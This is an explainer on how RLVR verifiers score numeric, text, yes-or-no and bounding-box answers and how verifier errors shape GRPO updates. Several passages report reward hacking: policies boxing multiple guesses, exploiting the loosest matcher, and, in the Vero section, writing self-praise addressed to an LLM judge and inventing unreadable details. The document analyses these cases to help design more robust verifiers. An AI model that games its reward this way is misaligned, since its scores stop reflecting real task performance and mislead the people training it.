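# Verifiers for numeric, text, yes-or-no and bounding-box answers in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

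## How a checked answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each question several times, and the program scores each attempt by comparing its final answer with a stored correct one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It uses only these scores, not worked solutions, so what the model learns depends heavily on the program that computes them.

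The model being trained is the *policy*, and each response it generates to a training question is a *rollout*. The *verifier* is the program, or sometimes another model, that compares a rollout's answer with the stored *reference answer* and returns the reward.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues named reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards in *Tülu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. DeepSeek-AI then popularized the method with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which a model trained on rule-based rewards alone raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

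Before RLVR, the reward usually came from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people would prefer. Lambert and colleagues replaced it with a verifier, a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the verifier extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the reference. Their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the GSM8K test questions. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's reward gave noisier results than the verifier alone. *DeepSeek-R1* gives another reason for avoiding learned reward models in reasoning tasks: over a long training run, the policy finds ways to raise its score without getting better at the task.

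A fixed rule is a program that somebody wrote, and it can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) dispute many researchers' assumption that a fixed rule is harder to game.

### From scores to advantages

A score of 1 does not settle how strongly training should reinforce a rollout. If the policy already gets a question right every time, one more correct answer is no news. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by grading on a curve. It compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same question. (The older algorithm PPO, which Tülu 3 used, trains another model of about the policy's size to estimate what score to expect. GRPO takes the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.)

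For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it can't be zero. Every token of the rollout (a token is a word or a piece of one) then gets the same advantage. If it is positive, the update makes those tokens more likely in that context; if it is negative, less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalises drift away from a fixed earlier model, but neither device enters the formula above.

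Suppose the question is "What is the probability that two fair dice add up to an odd number?", with the reference answer 0.5, and the policy produces eight rollouts. Rollouts A and B end in 0.5 and 1/2, which are both correct. Rollout C ends in 0.55, and the other five are further off. A verifier that judges all eight correctly returns two 1s and six 0s. These rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so A and B each get an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong rollout gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$.

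Now suppose the verifier compares the answers character by character. "1/2" is not the same string as "0.5", so B scores 0. This is a *false negative*, a correct answer that the verifier rejects. The mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.331. A's advantage rises to +2.65, and B's falls to −0.38, the same as the wrong answers'.

The opposite mistake is a *false positive*, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer. A numeric check that allowed errors of up to 0.1 would correctly accept 1/2 but would also accept C's 0.55.

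| Verdicts | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Each of the other five (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All eight right | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| B rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| C accepted | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| A and B both rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B loses its reward. Worse, the advantage applies to every token, so the update makes B's whole chain of reasoning less likely, including the steps it shares with A. Part of the contrast between A and B is also the use of decimals or fractions, which is irrelevant to dice, but GRPO has no way to exclude it from the update.

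A's jump to +2.65 looks like compensation, but it mostly isn't. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact size of a GRPO update when rewards are only 0 or 1 (setting aside the limit and the penalty mentioned above). If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts score 1, the update for the question is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

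Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in which to change the weights to make the accepted rollouts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the rejected ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.43 when two of eight rollouts succeed and 0.33 when one does. So rejecting B reduces the multiplier on the whole update by about a quarter, and it also puts B in $\bar{s}_-$ when it belongs in $\bar{s}_+$.

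*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact advantages depend on convention. The figures here divide by $G$ inside the standard deviation. For the correctly scored group, code that divides by $G-1$ instead gives +1.62 and −0.54, and the variant Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives +0.75 and −0.25. The signs are the same in each case, and B is still among the failures.

When a question is very hard for the policy, all eight rollouts in a group may be wrong. If the verifier accepts one by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. Correct verdicts would have produced no update, so the entire training signal comes from the error. When a question is very easy, all eight rollouts may be correct, and if the verifier rejects one by mistake, that rollout gets −2.65.

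### Groups with equal scores

When all the rollouts in a group get the same score, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group get the same score is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is about 10% at $p = 0.25$ but 66% at $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates for one mid-sized model, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. Equal scores are more likely in groups of four. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) logged 800 groups of four while training a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, and 69% had equal scores. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained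 a model on questions about driving scenes, and by the end of the run 100% of groups had equal scores.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, so when all rollouts in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero. Nie and colleagues instead gave every accepted rollout +1 and every rejected one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. With groups of four, this raised GSM8K accuracy to 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for group-relative advantages. The gap shrank to about four points with groups of eight, so wasted rollouts seem to be mainly a problem for small groups, at least on that dataset.

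False negatives waste more groups. If the verifier rejects both A and B, all eight answers to the dice question get the same score, and the training log looks the same as if the policy had failed eight times. Someone reading the log would probably conclude that the question was too hard.

### Binary and graded rewards

The rewards so far have been *binary*, meaning the score is either 0 or 1. A *graded reward* can also take values in between, which suits answers that can be nearly right. *TARS* (2026), a method for training models on specialised image recognition, uses both. A class label scores 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, while a predicted box around an object is scored in proportion to how well it overlaps the true box.

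Suppose four rollouts draw boxes that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. With a binary verifier and a pass mark of 0.5, the advantages would be −1, −1, +1 and +1, so training would reinforce the best box no more than the second best. If all four boxes fell below the pass mark, their binary scores would tie and the policy would learn nothing from them, while graded scores would still rank them.

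Grading has a cost under GRPO, though. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so rewards of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 produce exactly the same four advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A difference of a hundredth, which may be well within the error of whoever drew the reference box, gets the same weight as a difference of a fifth. (For the same reason it doesn't matter to GRPO whether a correct answer earns 1 or the 10 that Tülu 3 paid.)

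False positives and false negatives are easiest to define for binary rewards. Gupta and Joshi define both relative to the reward the designer intended, which is usually for a correct final answer. If the designer wanted to reward sound reasoning, a right answer reached by a lucky mistake would also be a false positive. A graded verifier can also be partly wrong. If a bounding box should score 0.8 but gets 0.6, it is neither accepted nor rejected, but its reward is too low relative to those of the other sampled boxes.

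Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 750 responses to mathematics problems. The strictest recognised only 10.1% of the correct answers and accepted 0.3% of the wrong ones. The best recognised 68.4% and accepted no wrong answers. The problems came from a benchmark of answers that are hard to check, so error rates should be lower on ordinary training data. False positives still matter despite being rare, because the ones that the policy can learn to trigger do the most harm over a whole training run, according to Gupta and Joshi.

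### Four kinds of answer

A verifier goes wrong in different ways depending on whether the answer is a number, a short text, a yes-or-no value or a *bounding box*, which is a rectangle drawn around something in an image. The text and box questions below come from the training data for *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe for training models to reason about images. The yes-or-no question is adapted from a multiple-choice question in the same data, with the options removed and the correct answer changed from "No" to "false".

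| Answer type | Question | Reference answer | A rollout's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | What is the probability that two fair dice add up to an odd number? | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Short text | What kind of bird is this? | Seagull | Seagull |
| Yes or no | Is there any obstacle blocking the robot from reaching the drawer? | false | No. |
| Bounding box | Where is the surveillance camera? | [550, 34, 570, 54] | [551, 34, 571, 54] |

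The simplest verifier is string equality, which accepts an answer only if it matches the reference character for character. Of these four answers, it accepts only the seagull answer.

The same number can be written in many ways, so a verifier has to read "1/2" as a quantity rather than as text. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used checkers on rewritten answers that were equal to the reference by construction. One of them, which cleans up formatting and then compares strings, still rejected about a quarter of the rewrites that involved fractions and decimals. The expression verifier in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is meant for such cases, and its sample call checks a predicted 2/3 against a reference of 4/6.

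Yes-or-no answers can be worded in different ways. A dataset may store the reference answer as the programming value "false", while the policy writes "No." Trimming punctuation and changing capitals won't make these match, so the verifier needs a list of words that count as yes and another of words that count as no.

The two box strings in the table describe different rectangles, rather than one answer spelled two ways. The four numbers are the left, top, right and bottom edges, and the predicted box sits one unit to the right of the reference, which is one pixel on an image 1,000 pixels wide. No user would care about that difference, and a second person drawing the reference by hand could easily have put the box there. The boxes' *intersection over union* (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is 380/420, or about 0.90. String equality gives the prediction 0, the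 same score it would give a box in the opposite corner of the image. A box verifier therefore has to measure how far apart two answers are, which is why box rewards are so often graded.

Comparing strings is roughly the right approach only for short text answers. Even there, an exact match rejects "seagull" when the reference answer is "Seagull".

A single training run can include all four answer types. *Look Before You Reason* (2026) applies separate matching rules to numeric, true-or-false and text answers. It also adds small rewards for boxes that a program can read and whose centres are close to the target's.

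## Finding the answer in a response and choosing its verifier

The dice example compared "1/2" with "0.5" as though the policy had written nothing else, but a real rollout is usually a long piece of reasoning with the answer near the end. Before any comparison, a program has to locate the answer, parse it (turn the text into a value with a type, such as a number or a list of boxes) and choose the verifier for that type. Mistakes in these steps produce the same 0s and 1s as mistakes in the comparison, and GRPO computes advantages from them in the same way.

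### Locating the answer

Developers usually tell the policy in the prompt how to mark its answer. The common markers are a pair of tags, the LaTeX typesetting command `\boxed{}`, and JSON, a structured text format that suits lists of bounding boxes. Vero uses all three. The policy writes its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. A short answer also goes in `\boxed{}`, and boxes on an image go in a JSON list.

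If there are no markers, the program has to search for something that looks like an answer. Taking the last number, as Tülu 3 does for GSM8K, works well for grade-school arithmetic because the answers are plain numbers and tend to come last. Suppose a rollout on the dice question reads: "Each die has 6 faces, so there are 36 equally likely outcomes, and 18 of them have an odd sum. The probability is 1/2." Taking the first number gives 6, which comes from the reasoning, and taking the last gives 2, because a simple search for digits splits "1/2" into 1 and 2. Both rules reject a correct answer. The first-number rule also does more harm over a training run, because the policy's reward depends only on the first number it writes.

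Answer markers fix most of these problems but introduce a few bugs. If a policy follows the prompt and writes `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, a search that stops at the first closing brace returns `\frac{1`. The program has to count braces to find the one that closes `\boxed{`.

A rollout can also contain several boxed answers, often because the policy boxes an intermediate result or revises its answer. But if the program accepts a rollout whenever any box matches the reference, the policy can box 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 and collect the reward if one of them is right. To discourage this, Sarch and colleagues halve the format score when an answer that belongs in a single box has no box or more than one, which lowers the total reward by 0.1. A correct answer is worth 0.8 in the same reward, so under an "any box" rule a second guess would still raise the expected reward if it added more than a one-in-eight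 chance of being right. The penalty therefore works only alongside an extraction rule that selects one answer. The usual choice is the last box, and the test prompts in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* call for the final answer there.

The same work uses a language model to extract the answer during training. The extractor is given the question, the response, a description of what to look for and the type of value wanted, and a fixed program then compares the value it returns with the reference. The extractor isn't given the reference, because it might then return 0.5 for a rollout that doesn't contain 0.5. It isn't given the image either, because it might then answer the question itself. This method can handle free-form responses that a search pattern can't, but the extractor makes mistakes too. The trained model, which also judges the criteria that no program can check,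 scored 95.0% on held-out criteria.

### From text to a typed value

Parsing can fail on the policy's answer or on the reference, and the two need different treatment.

When an answer doesn't parse, most verifiers return 0. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026), a study of GRPO with very small groups, does this for MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The rule makes sense if the policy wrote a malformed answer, since the policy can learn to stop doing that, but not if the answer was fine and the parser was too narrow.

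*One RL to See Them All* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called V-Triune to train one model on eight visual tasks, and its detection prompt shows how easily this could happen. The prompt gives the policy a sample answer with field names in single quotes. Python writes lists that way, but JSON requires double quotes, so a strict JSON parser rejects the whole string. V-Triune's own parser presumably accepts both. But anyone who reused the prompt with a standard JSON library would give a score of 0 to every output that copied the sample's format faithfully, and in the log those scores would look like a failure to find objects in images.

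A simple safeguard is to count parse failures separately from wrong answers, even if both earn 0. Ma and colleagues partly do this by logging accuracy and format rewards for each of their 18 data sources, which can reveal a collapse in one source's reward that the overall average might hide.

Some verifiers give partial credit when an answer has the right value but is written differently from the reference. For GSM8K, Kim gives a reward of 2 for an exact string match, 1.5 for a different string with the same numeric value, and 0 otherwise. Suppose all eight rollouts are right, but four write "72" and four write "72.0". Plain GRPO gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. These are the same advantages it would assign if four answers matched exactly and four were wrong, so the policy is trained just as strongly on notation, for a question it had already solved.

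If the reference answer can't be parsed, no rollout can be scored as correct. Kim's rule for MATH is to give every rollout a constant reward of 1 and skip the example. Under GRPO, a constant reward of 1 or 0 produces no update by itself, because every rollout in the group has the same score. But Kim also describes an optional format reward of 1 for any response that contains a `\boxed{}`. If this were added to the constant, it would be the only difference between rollouts, and the policy would learn from that question only to produce boxes. With the fixed rewards of +1 and −1 that Nie and colleagues tried, a constant pass would reinforce every rollout, right or wrong. It is therefore better to skip the example than to rely on the constant reward.

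It's better to find these references before training starts. Ma and colleagues drop reasoning questions whose reference contains an equals sign, a bracket, a parenthesis or a semicolon, because a policy that leaves the symbol out can fail the comparison even with the right number. They also drop references longer than 20 characters. Sarch and colleagues have a language model rewrite references, removing units and currency symbols and converting numbers to decimals, and they discard what still can't be checked reliably. In their test, this raised the score on knowledge and recognition questions from 62.5 to 64.6 and changed the chart and STEM scores by only 0.1 in either direction.

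Both approaches make the verifier look better by removing the questions it can't handle. Ma and colleagues exclude answers containing symbols used in intervals, coordinate pairs and equations, so their policy is not trained on reasoning questions with such answers.

### How large a format reward can be

Since extraction depends on layout, many setups pay for layout separately. V-Triune's *format reward* for box tasks looks for four tags, which open and close the reasoning and the answer:

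$$R_{\text{format}} = 0.25 \sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathbf{1}[\text{tag } i \text{ appears exactly once}]$$

A response that omits or duplicates one tag gets 0.75. The formula only counts tags, so a response with the four tags and nothing between them gets the full score. The total reward is a weighted sum of this tag score and the accuracy reward, with the weights stored alongside each training question.

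Vero's format reward requires the reasoning to be non-empty. It is 0 if the tags are wrong, 1 if everything is in order, and 0.5 if the tags are right but a short answer has no box or several. The total is

$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{overlong}}$$

where the last term is a penalty for very long responses. Leaving that aside, a correct answer in the right layout scores 1.0 and a wrong one in the right layout scores 0.2. A correct answer with broken tags scores 0.8, provided that the program can still find it.

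More generally, suppose a correct answer is worth $w_a$ and everything else together is worth at most $w_f$. A correct rollout is certain to outscore a wrong one only if $w_f < w_a$. Vero's format reward easily meets this condition, but its length penalty narrowly fails to. The penalty grows from 0 to −1 over the last 2,048 tokens before the length limit, so a correct, well-formatted rollout that ends more than 80% of the way through that range scores less than a short wrong one.

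The reward in *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025), a method for training small models to answer questions about charts, is well past the limit. It gives one point each for the layout, a response length within set bounds, and the correct answer. If the layout is right, a correct rollout that runs slightly too long gets 2 points, the same as a wrong rollout of the right length. The full reward adds points for naming the chart type, reconstructing the data table and reasoning in the expected style. A table that parses as JSON earns 0.5 even if every cell is wrong. The resulting models still beat ones trained on worked examples, so ties like this can't have dominated training, but the reward doesn't rule them out.

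A format penalty can outweigh a difference in accuracy more easily when accuracy is graded. In Vero, a rollout that breaks the tags loses 0.2, the same as if the IoU of its box dropped by 0.25. A correctly tagged box with an IoU of 0.6 therefore scores higher than a box with broken tags and an IoU of 0.8. If that ordering is unacceptable, the format weight has to be smaller than any difference in accuracy that matters, and for boxes even small differences can matter.

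GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify small differences in format reward. Suppose all eight rollouts give wrong answers, seven in the right format and one without its box. Vero's rewards are seven 0.2s and one 0.1, and the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, the same as for seven correct answers and one wrong one. Cutting the format weight from 0.2 to 0.02 would not change these advantages, because the rewards differ only in format. Early in training this is probably useful, as it teaches the format before the policy can solve anything. Later, the hardest questions mostly train formatting. Sinha and colleagues avoid the magnification by dividing by the standard deviation only when it exceeds 1.

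Another option is to multiply the accuracy and format rewards. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) train *Aryabhata 2*, a model for Indian science and engineering entrance exams, with $R = R_{\text{accuracy}} \times R_{\text{format}}$. A wrong answer scores 0 whatever its format, but a correct answer can also score 0 if its format term is 0. The format term depends on the length of the final explanation and on its share of the whole output. It is 0 if the explanation has fewer than 100 characters or if the program can't find where the reasoning ends. A correct explanation of 300 characters in an output of 2,000 scores 0.8 for length and 0.5 for its share, so the rollout gets 0.4. A correct answer of just "1/2" gets 0. This is deliberate, since the students who use the model want explanations, but it makes the reward a poor measure of accuracy.

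Multiplication also prevents the policy from learning the layout from questions it always gets wrong, because every reward in the group is 0. Rastogi and colleagues start with 300 training steps on questions that the original model solved in four out of four attempts. Nearly every rollout on those questions is correct, so the reward depends mostly on the format term.

*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gates its extra reward terms on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer gets only its accuracy score, while a correct one gets a weighted average of accuracy, visual grounding (whether the points that the reasoning refers to lie on the right objects) and reasoning quality. With the paper's weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, a correct answer that scores 0 on the other two terms still gets 1/2.1, or about 0.48, while a wrong answer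 gets 0. The extra terms can therefore rank correct rollouts against each other without raising the score of a wrong one.

### Choosing the verifier

*Routing* is the choice of which comparison to run once the program has a value and a reference. Developers do it in roughly four ways, which differ mainly in who decides and when.

**Storing the type with the question.** In V-Triune, each training sample includes the name of its verifier, settings for that verifier, the weights for accuracy and format, and a label for the sample's source. The training code reads the name and sends the rollout to that verifier. V-Triune has only two verifiers. One uses Math-Verify, an open-source library that parses and compares mathematical answers, and the other scores bounding boxes by intersection over union (IoU), with a minimum overlap that rises during training.

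The advantage of a stored type is that a person can check it before the run, and nothing that the policy writes can change it. It also makes new tasks easy to add. Ma and colleagues added about 3,000 questions about locating buttons and other elements on screens by pointing them at the existing box verifier. The score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of that skill, rose from 23.91 to 31.68. (The gain presumably comes from the new data. The routing just meant that nobody had to touch the training code.)

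The label can still be too coarse. V-Triune sends questions about reading text in images to the mathematics library, so its developers had to discard any such question whose reference answer the library couldn't verify. And if a whole dataset gets one label, any question in it that needs a different verifier gets the wrong one.

**Inferring the type from the reference.** Many datasets have no type labels. Sinha and colleagues pick the comparison by looking at whether the answer is text or a number. Text has to match exactly after lowercasing and removing trailing symbols, and a number has to satisfy

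$$\frac{|\hat{y} - y^*|}{|y^*|} \le \tau$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the policy's answer, $y^*$ is the reference and $\tau$ is a small tolerance. The tolerance is there because nobody can read an exact value off a bar chart.

The same formula also applies to years, however. If the question is "In which year did sales peak?" and the reference is 2015, a tolerance of 1% accepts every year from 1995 to 2035, and a tolerance of 5% accepts every year from 1915 to 2115. On most charts with years along the bottom, the policy could get full reward under either tolerance by naming any year on the axis, so training would not encourage it to read the bars. House numbers, page numbers and the numbers on sports shirts have the same problem because they are labels, and a close answer is still wrong.

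Yes-or-no questions can go to the wrong verifier when a dataset stores their references as Boolean values. In Python, `True` and `False` are integers equal to 1 and 0, so routing code that checks for a number before it checks for a Boolean sends all of these questions to the numeric verifier.

For the question about the robot and the drawer, the reference `False` then becomes 0. The correct answer "No." isn't a number, so it fails to parse and scores 0. An answer of "0" may also fail, because the formula above divides by the reference, and division by zero is an error. If the code catches errors and returns 0, the entire group scores 0 without any warning. A reference of `True` doesn't cause a division error, so "1" passes, but "Yes" still fails to parse. A policy might well learn during training to answer "1" instead of "Yes". One line of code that tests for Booleans first fixes the problem.

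**Trying several matchers in turn.** A cascade avoids the need to choose a single matcher by running several in order and accepting the answer as soon as one matches. Rastogi and colleagues first check whether the two strings are equal, ignoring case. If they aren't, they compare the answers as numbers and accept a difference of up to 1% of the larger value or 0.01, whichever is greater. If that fails too, they pass both answers to Math-Verify.

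The appeal is that a correct answer needs to satisfy only one matcher. "1/2" fails the string comparison with "0.5", but a later stage can rescue it. A cascade rejects a correct answer only if every matcher rejects it, so its false negative rate can't be higher than that of its best matcher. By the same logic, a wrong answer gets through if it fools any of them. If matcher $i$ wrongly accepts a fraction $p_i$ of wrong answers, then the false positive rate of the cascade satisfies

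$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; p_{\text{cascade}} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i$$

Here are some invented rates for a cascade of three:

| Matcher | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| String | 40% | 0.1% |
| Numeric | 15% | 2% |
| Symbolic | 10% | 1% |
| Cascade, if errors are independent | 0.6% | 3.1% |

Assuming that the matchers' errors are independent understates the cascade's false negative rate. All three matchers will tend to reject a correct answer written in an unusual notation, so the real rate would be between 0.6% and 10%. The false positive rate can't drop below the loosest matcher's 2%.

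This tradeoff would be excellent for marking an exam, but in training, a single false positive in a group of eight wrong rollouts determines the whole update. If the rollouts err independently, the chance that at least one of the eight is wrongly accepted is about 0.8% with the string matcher alone and about 22% with the cascade. The policy can also learn to exploit the weakest matcher, since fooling that one is enough to pass the cascade.

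Putting the strict matcher first doesn't make the cascade stricter. With a reference of 2015, the string comparison correctly rejects 2030, but the numeric comparison then accepts it because the difference of 15 is less than 1% of 2030. The order affects the cascade's speed but not its verdict, as long as every matcher gives the same reward.

Restricting which matchers run does help. Rastogi and colleagues store each question's type and use the full cascade only for numerical and fill-in questions. True-or-false questions get string comparison alone, which avoids the Boolean trap. For multiple-choice questions they compare the option labels, and give half credit if a single-answer response gives the right option's value but the label doesn't match. They found that these rules covered almost all cases in practice, though they give no error rates for the cascade.

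Tan and colleagues' verifier, Argos, uses a multimodal language model to choose how each answer is scored. The prompt describes the available scoring functions and instructs the model to pick exactly one of three for the answer: exact match for yes-or-no answers, option letters and counts; a 5% tolerance for continuous quantities; or a second model's judgement of meaning for open text. Unlike the chart formula, a model can tell from the question that "2015" is a year. But the instructions don't mention years, so the model has to infer that they need an exact match. An earlier passage in the prompt also conflicts with the instruction to pick only one function, because it recommends adding the judgement of meaning whenever both answers are non-empty.

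The more serious worry is that Argos chooses the scoring function after the policy has answered, based partly on the policy's answer and reasoning. Two rollouts for the same question can therefore get different comparisons, perhaps a 5% tolerance for "41.5" and a judgement of meaning for "roughly forty", and GRPO will rank their scores as if they were on the same scale. In principle, the policy could also learn to phrase its answers to get the more lenient function. Tan and colleagues don't report this happening. Their evidence for the adaptive verifier is a small run in which visual grounding and validation scores fell when training used only the final answer, but held up better with Argos. Because Argos also adds grounding and reasoning rewards, this comparison can't show whether the model chose the scoring functions well.

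*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses models to choose verifiers before training. For each question, the models write a list of criteria and tag each criterion with a verifier, such as text, expression, time, list, box or point. The choice then stays the same for every rollout, as it does with a stored type. The models can use only the tags that suit the task, such as text for questions about reading text, and box or point for questions about locating an object.

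In this work, a verifier may check only a value that the response contains. Without this rule, a model could turn a vague requirement into a true-or-false statement, have the extractor judge whether the response satisfies it, and then "verify" that the extractor returned true. That final check would be deterministic but would add nothing to the extractor's judgment.

Training with these criteria beat ordinary RLVR by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. Again, the method changes ordinary RLVR in several ways at once, including by giving partial credit for intermediate steps.

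For numbers, short texts, yes-or-no values and boxes, storing a type with each question looks like the safest of the four methods. A person or a model can assign the type once, with the question in view, and anyone can audit it. Inferring the type from the reference answer is a reasonable way to draft these labels, provided that a person checks the years and Booleans.

### What routing gained in Vero

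Vero has one of the more complete sets of routes, and Sarch and colleagues tested it against a single verifier. There are ten:

| Route | Score | Basis of the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| String match | 0 or 1 | Equality after normalisation |
| Multiple choice | 0 or 1 | The option letter |
| Numeric | 0 or 1 | Math-Verify, with an optional tolerance |
| List match | 0 or 1 | Equality with any one of several accepted strings, such as synonyms |
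| Ordering | 0 to 1 | Full credit for the exact order, reduced credit for the right items in the wrong order |
| Web action | 0 to 1 | Share of the required fields (action, target, value) that are right |
| Grounding | 0 to 1 | Overlap between predicted and reference boxes, after pairing them up |
| Clicking | 0 to 1 | Whether the point falls inside the reference box |
| Instruction following | 0 to 1 | Share of checkable constraints that the response meets, such as a length limit |
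| Model as judge | 0 to 1 | A language model's mark out of 10 |

Numbers, short texts and boxes each have a home here. Yes-or-no answers don't, because Sarch and colleagues discarded datasets of binary questions.

The judge scores captions and other open-ended responses, and it was the verifier that the policy learned to game in early runs. Some responses included remarks addressed to the judge, such as "This satisfies all requirements", and one included an explanation for leaving out the `\boxed{}`. Others contained made-up details that can't be read off a screenshot, like exact colour codes. The developers changed the judge's instructions to give the lowest mark to any response containing self-praise, and they report that this was enough to stop the gaming.

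For the comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images and text, on the same 600,000 questions with two different rewards. One run used Math-Verify for everything and the other used the ten routes. The scores are averages over 30 benchmarks:

| Category (number of benchmarks) | Before training | Mathematics verifier alone | Ten routes | Gain from routing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
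| Charts and text in images (6) | 57.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 | +0.5 |
| STEM (4) | 41.0 | 46.1 | 46.7 | +0.6 |
| Spatial reasoning and action (5) | 55.1 | 58.5 | 59.4 | +0.9 |
| Knowledge and recognition (4) | 49.4 | 50.1 | 53.5 | +3.4 |
| Grounding, counting and search (8) | 50.1 | 51.0 | 55.0 | +4.0 |
| Captioning and instruction following (3) | 64.8 | 34.3 | 70.6 | +36.3 |
| Overall (30) | 52.4 | 51.8 | 57.2 | +5.4 |

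Training with a mathematics verifier improved on the original model in five of the six categories, but a large drop in the sixth, captioning and instruction following, cancelled those gains in the overall score. When each category is weighted by its number of benchmarks, that category accounts for about two-thirds of routing's 5.4-point overall lead. Over the other 27 benchmarks, routing was ahead by about 2 points.

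A mathematics library can't score a caption, but poor scoring of captions probably doesn't fully explain the collapse. In another experiment, Sarch and colleagues left out the captioning and instruction-following questions and trained on the other five categories, with answers in tags. The score on those open-ended benchmarks fell from 64.8 to 26.8 because the policy had started giving terse answers to everything. Better instructions and boxed answers brought it back to 47.7, but it passed the original model's score only when the training data included open-ended questions and a judge to score them. The 36-point gap therefore mostly measures the value of having some usable reward for open-ended writing, not the value of comparing numbers or bounding boxes correctly.

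The gains of 3.4 and 4.0 are more relevant here. Knowledge questions often have short text answers and grounding questions often have boxes, and a library built for mathematical expressions suits neither. These are the two categories where training with the mathematics verifier barely improved on the original model (by 0.7 and 0.9), as one would expect if much of its feedback there was useless.

The differences of less than a point for charts, STEM and spatial reasoning are too small to rely on. The grounding score for the same starting model and dataset is 57.1 in the paper's main results but 55.0 in this comparison, so scores can evidently vary by a point or two for reasons other than routing. One good mathematics verifier seems to do nearly as well as ten routes when most answers are numbers or option letters.

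## Numeric answers and tolerance

A numeric verifier parses "1/2" and "0.5" into the same number, so it counts them as equal. But some correct answers don't exactly equal their reference. If a dataset stores one third as 0.33 and the policy answers 1/3, the two differ by about 0.0033, and someone has to decide in advance whether that is close enough. The largest error that still earns credit is the *tolerance*.

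### Absolute, relative and combined tolerance

Write $\hat{y}$ for the policy's answer and $y^*$ for the reference, as before. An absolute tolerance accepts errors up to a fixed amount $a$, a relative tolerance accepts errors up to a fraction $\tau$ of the reference, and a combined tolerance uses whichever allowance is larger:

$$|\hat{y} - y^*| \le a \qquad\quad |\hat{y} - y^*| \le \tau\,|y^*| \qquad\quad |\hat{y} - y^*| \le \max(a,\ \tau\,|y^*|)$$

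With $a = 0.01$ and $\tau = 1\%$, the accepted ranges are:

| Reference | Absolute | Relative | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0 only | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 0.0005 | −0.0095 to 0.0105 | 0.000495 to 0.000505 | −0.0095 to 0.0105 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 50 | 49.99 to 50.01 | 49.5 to 50.5 | 49.5 to 50.5 |
| 20,000 | 19,999.99 to 20,000.01 | 19,800 to 20,200 | 19,800 to 20,200 |

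An absolute tolerance does not scale with the reference answer. A tolerance of 0.01 is sensible for prices but far too strict for a population estimate. It is far too loose for a reference of 0.0005, where it accepts both 0 and an answer twenty times too large.

A relative tolerance scales with the reference, so it allows no error when the reference is zero, and a policy that computes 0.0000001 gets no reward. References near zero cause almost as serious a problem when they come from a subtraction. If two bars on a chart stand at 20.1 and 20.0, a person could easily misread either by 0.1, but a 5% tolerance on their difference allows an error of only 0.005.

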